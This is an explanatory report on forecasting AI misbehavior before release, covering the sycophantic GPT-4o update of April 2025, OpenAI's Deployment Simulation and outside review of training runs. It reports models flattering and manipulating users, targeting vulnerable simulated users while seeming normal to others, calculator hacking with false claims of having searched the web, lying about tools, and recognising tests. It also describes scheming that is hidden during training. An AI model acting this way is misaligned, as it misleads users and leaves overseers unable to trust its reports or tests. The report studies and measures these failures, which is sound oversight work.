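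## Forecasts checked against deployed systems

Outsiders can rarely check a forecast against a widely used product, because only the developer has the training recipe, the test results and the users' conversations. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of a GPT-4o update that was far more sycophantic than the company expected, and of a later method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave.

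### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the GPT‑4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

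During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to the model's memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

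Changes that are harmless individually can increase sycophancy when combined. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that correcting a user's mistake earns 0.2 more reward than agreeing with it, and that each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.08. Correcting still earns 0.12 more after any one change, but after all three, agreeing earns 0.04 more and training starts to increase sycophancy.

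OpenAI's standard tests before the release, including tests of behavior, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which overlap with what the new signal rewarded in training, so a model that had learned to earn ratings through flattery would do well in both training and the A/B test.

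Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management went ahead because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI also acknowledges that it put the users' response ahead of its testers' doubts.

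None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release.

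The previous version may also have been too sycophantic. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated copy of the New York Times investigation, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the update, from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A test that only compared the update with the previous version would have missed any problem they shared.

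### Whether the recipe could have warned OpenAI

The new reward signal was a reason for concern before training began. Five months earlier, Williams and Carroll (2024) had reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models trained with reinforcement learning on simulated user feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

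This warning is easy to single out in hindsight. At the time, OpenAI also had good reasons to use ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its first account, the company described ratings as an ordinary part of how it trains models. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but has not published how much each relied on ratings or how sycophantic each was. If several earlier updates had used ratings without trouble, a rule predicting noticeable sycophancy whenever ratings are used would have produced several false alarms.

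Someone relying on the experiment would have predicted the direction of the change in GPT-4o but underestimated how visible it would be. The experiment suggested that a model might manipulate a few vulnerable people while seeming normal to the rest, whereas the GPT-4o update was so sycophantic in general that OpenAI decided within days to withdraw it.

The recipe was therefore enough reason for OpenAI to test for sycophancy, which requires much less certainty than canceling a release. To forecast how sycophantic the model would become, OpenAI would also have needed the weights of the reward signals and the reward gap between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. It could have estimated the gap before training by scoring both kinds of response with the old and new rewards.

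### How Deployment Simulation works

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who ran the experiment with simulated feedback, later helped develop a forecasting method at OpenAI called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, removing the model's reply and everything after it.
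2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehavior, using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the candidate, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

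Suppose the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies for some behavior, which gives a forecast of 10 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 15 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. It would be off by the same factor if the rate were 6.7 per 100,000.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior and made a forecast for each category in the last three models, or 60 forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. The main results use the second set, which was blind to the real rates but not available to OpenAI when it released the model.

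### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Neither figure shows that the simulation predicts better than assuming the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so the old rates also correlate strongly with the new ones. The correlation with GPT-5.4's published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, and the median errors are factors of 1.47 and 1.53, respectively. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than the previous model's rates, but their final test did not support it (p = 0.66).

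The simulation was closer than the old rate to the deployed model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. This second comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change is badly wrong, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, and they can never predict one by assuming the old rate will hold.

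The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a rate would rise or fall. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, or 92 percent. With the other categories included, the figure was 84 percent. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13 cases. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored zero on the difficult prompts, so the test gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

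None of the 20 categories is sycophancy, calibration or over-refusal. The table shows the closest ones and two others that illustrate how much the accuracy varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
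| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two behaviors are related to sycophancy and the next two to how honestly a model conveys what it knows. For all four, GPT-5.2's rate predicted GPT-5.4's better than the simulation did. Emotional reliance changed the most of the four, becoming about two and a half times as common, although the simulation had forecast a slight decrease. The simulation did better on harmful requests, and it correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2.

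Even perfect forecasts of these categories would not show how well calibrated a model is or how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI notes that the method could measure any property of a model's replies. Adding a grader for sycophancy or such refusals would be straightforward, but nobody has published a comparison of these forecasts with real rates.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. The rates should have matched those of the original replies, but some differed widely, which showed that the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Using conversations from GPT-5.2's users instead of GPT-5.4's mattered less and would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI expects to fix much of the mismatch through better engineering.

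The rates also changed while the same model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast from the training recipe could not anticipate such changes, because the recipe stays fixed while the prompt and users' requests change.

### New and rare misbehavior

The simulation can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this form of reward hacking calculator hacking, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The automated auditor found the behavior in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. The test was retrospective and involved a single, fairly common problem, so it gives little evidence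 of how many new problems the auditor would miss. The simulation later underestimated the same behavior in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including one. A service that handled a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

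The simulation may also miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation, because it replaces only one reply and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tended to encourage a user a little more at each turn, the sampled conversations would not show the cumulative effect. The team's early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts much, but those experiments did not measure sycophancy specifically.

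Models seem less likely to recognize these simulations as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled as tests 5.4 percent of real ones, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and nearly all of those from traditional tests. The match was less close for a newer model working as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, in which another model imitated the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior 34 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times. Excluding tasks where either model showed awareness of being tested hardly changed the ratio of flags.

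### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers do not have ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

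*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones but not to detect a doubling in the rate. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 appeared at about the same rate as in ChatGPT, although the original conversations were two to three years old.

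An outsider would also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misalignment. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Concealed uncertainty is also one of six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, and forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for these six than for the rest. The public version is therefore least accurate for concealed uncertainty, the category closest to calibration.

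Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 check the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models that also had scores from Anthropic's Petri tool, the two methods produced nearly identical rankings (a rank correlation of 0.97). GPT-5.4 may have favored other OpenAI models, and replacing it with o3 does not rule this out because o3 is also an OpenAI model. The two tests could also agree without matching what users experience. For models from companies other than OpenAI, no one outside those companies could check the forecasts against real rates.

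### What each forecast costs

Acting on a forecast costs least when the forecast is made from the recipe alone, because the developer can still change the data before paying for the run. However, forecasts from data alone have been tested only on small fine-tuning runs, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model's behavior can depend heavily on how several changes combine.

Testing an earlier checkpoint also takes little compute, but by then the developer has done most of the training. A later training stage can still change the behavior, as RLVR changed Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions.

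When the finished candidate is tested, no further training is planned before release. Deployment Simulation requires a one-time investment in infrastructure, access to recent conversations, and enough computing power to generate and grade every reply. If the forecast is unfavorable, the developer can delay the release, repeat the last stages of training or try a different system prompt, but each of these costs more than changing a dataset at the start would have.

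The number of replies a developer needs to detect a 50 percent increase in a behavior depends mostly on how common the behavior is. If it rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 replies, samples of 100,000 from each model would contain about 10 and 15 cases, a difference that could easily be chance, so the developer would need about a million replies from each. If it rises from 5 to 7.5 percent of replies, samples of a thousand would usually contain about 50 and 75 cases, which is a fairly clear difference. Problems with the GPT-4o update became apparent within two days, so its sycophancy was probably common enough for a small simulation to detect, if someone had written a grader for it.

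### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom make the earliest kind of forecast for a leading model, one based on the training recipe alone, because companies publish so little about their recipes. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has two general paragraphs on data and training, in which OpenAI says it filtered diverse datasets and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. OpenAI says later in the card that it taught the model its behavior guidelines through varied examples. These passages do not give the model's size, the preference method or the reward signals.

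European Union rules require a separate document on training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the synthetic data. Someone forecasting sycophancy from the teacher models could start with these names, but the summary does not specify which models, if any, wrote chosen or rejected responses. It also discloses that OpenAI may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, but not whether OpenAI uses those users' ratings as a reward. A similar summary for GPT-4o would not have revealed the change that OpenAI later blamed for that model's sycophancy.

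Anthropic discloses about as little. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic sources. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item about the release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

System cards describe the finished model's behavior in more detail. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Even so, Sonnet 5 adopted most of the users' suggestions in the comparison with Opus 5. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports fewer refusals of harmless requests than for earlier models. OpenAI also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its tests and graders change. Outsiders therefore can't simply use the rates in one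 card to forecast the next model's behavior.

### Outside review of training runs

Independent reviewers could examine a recipe without making it public. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that they test intermediate checkpoints and inspect the SFT data, the reinforcement learning tasks, the reward models and the responses the model wrote during training. They would also review the developer's record of what it noticed during the run and how it responded.

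The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. Apollo Research argues that signs of scheming might appear partway through training and then disappear, so that tests of the finished model would miss them. Sycophancy is easier to detect in a finished model, so the case for reviewing intermediate checkpoints is weaker. But the same access would give forecasters of sycophancy information they lack. A data inspection could show that a developer had started using users' ratings as a reward, and a process review could show what the developer did when testers had doubts.

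Developers have reason to be reluctant, because an algorithm or a source of training data can be valuable to competitors and can be described in a few sentences. Apollo suggests starting with tests that developers run on their own checkpoints and with data from old training runs. It expects little delay to releases, since reviewers could work during training. Apollo has an interest in the adoption of these assessments because it intends to carry them out itself. It acknowledges that nobody yet has a proven method for them.

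Reviewers get much less access than this. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model often showed awareness of being tested. In September 2026, Apollo went further than its July proposal and called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.
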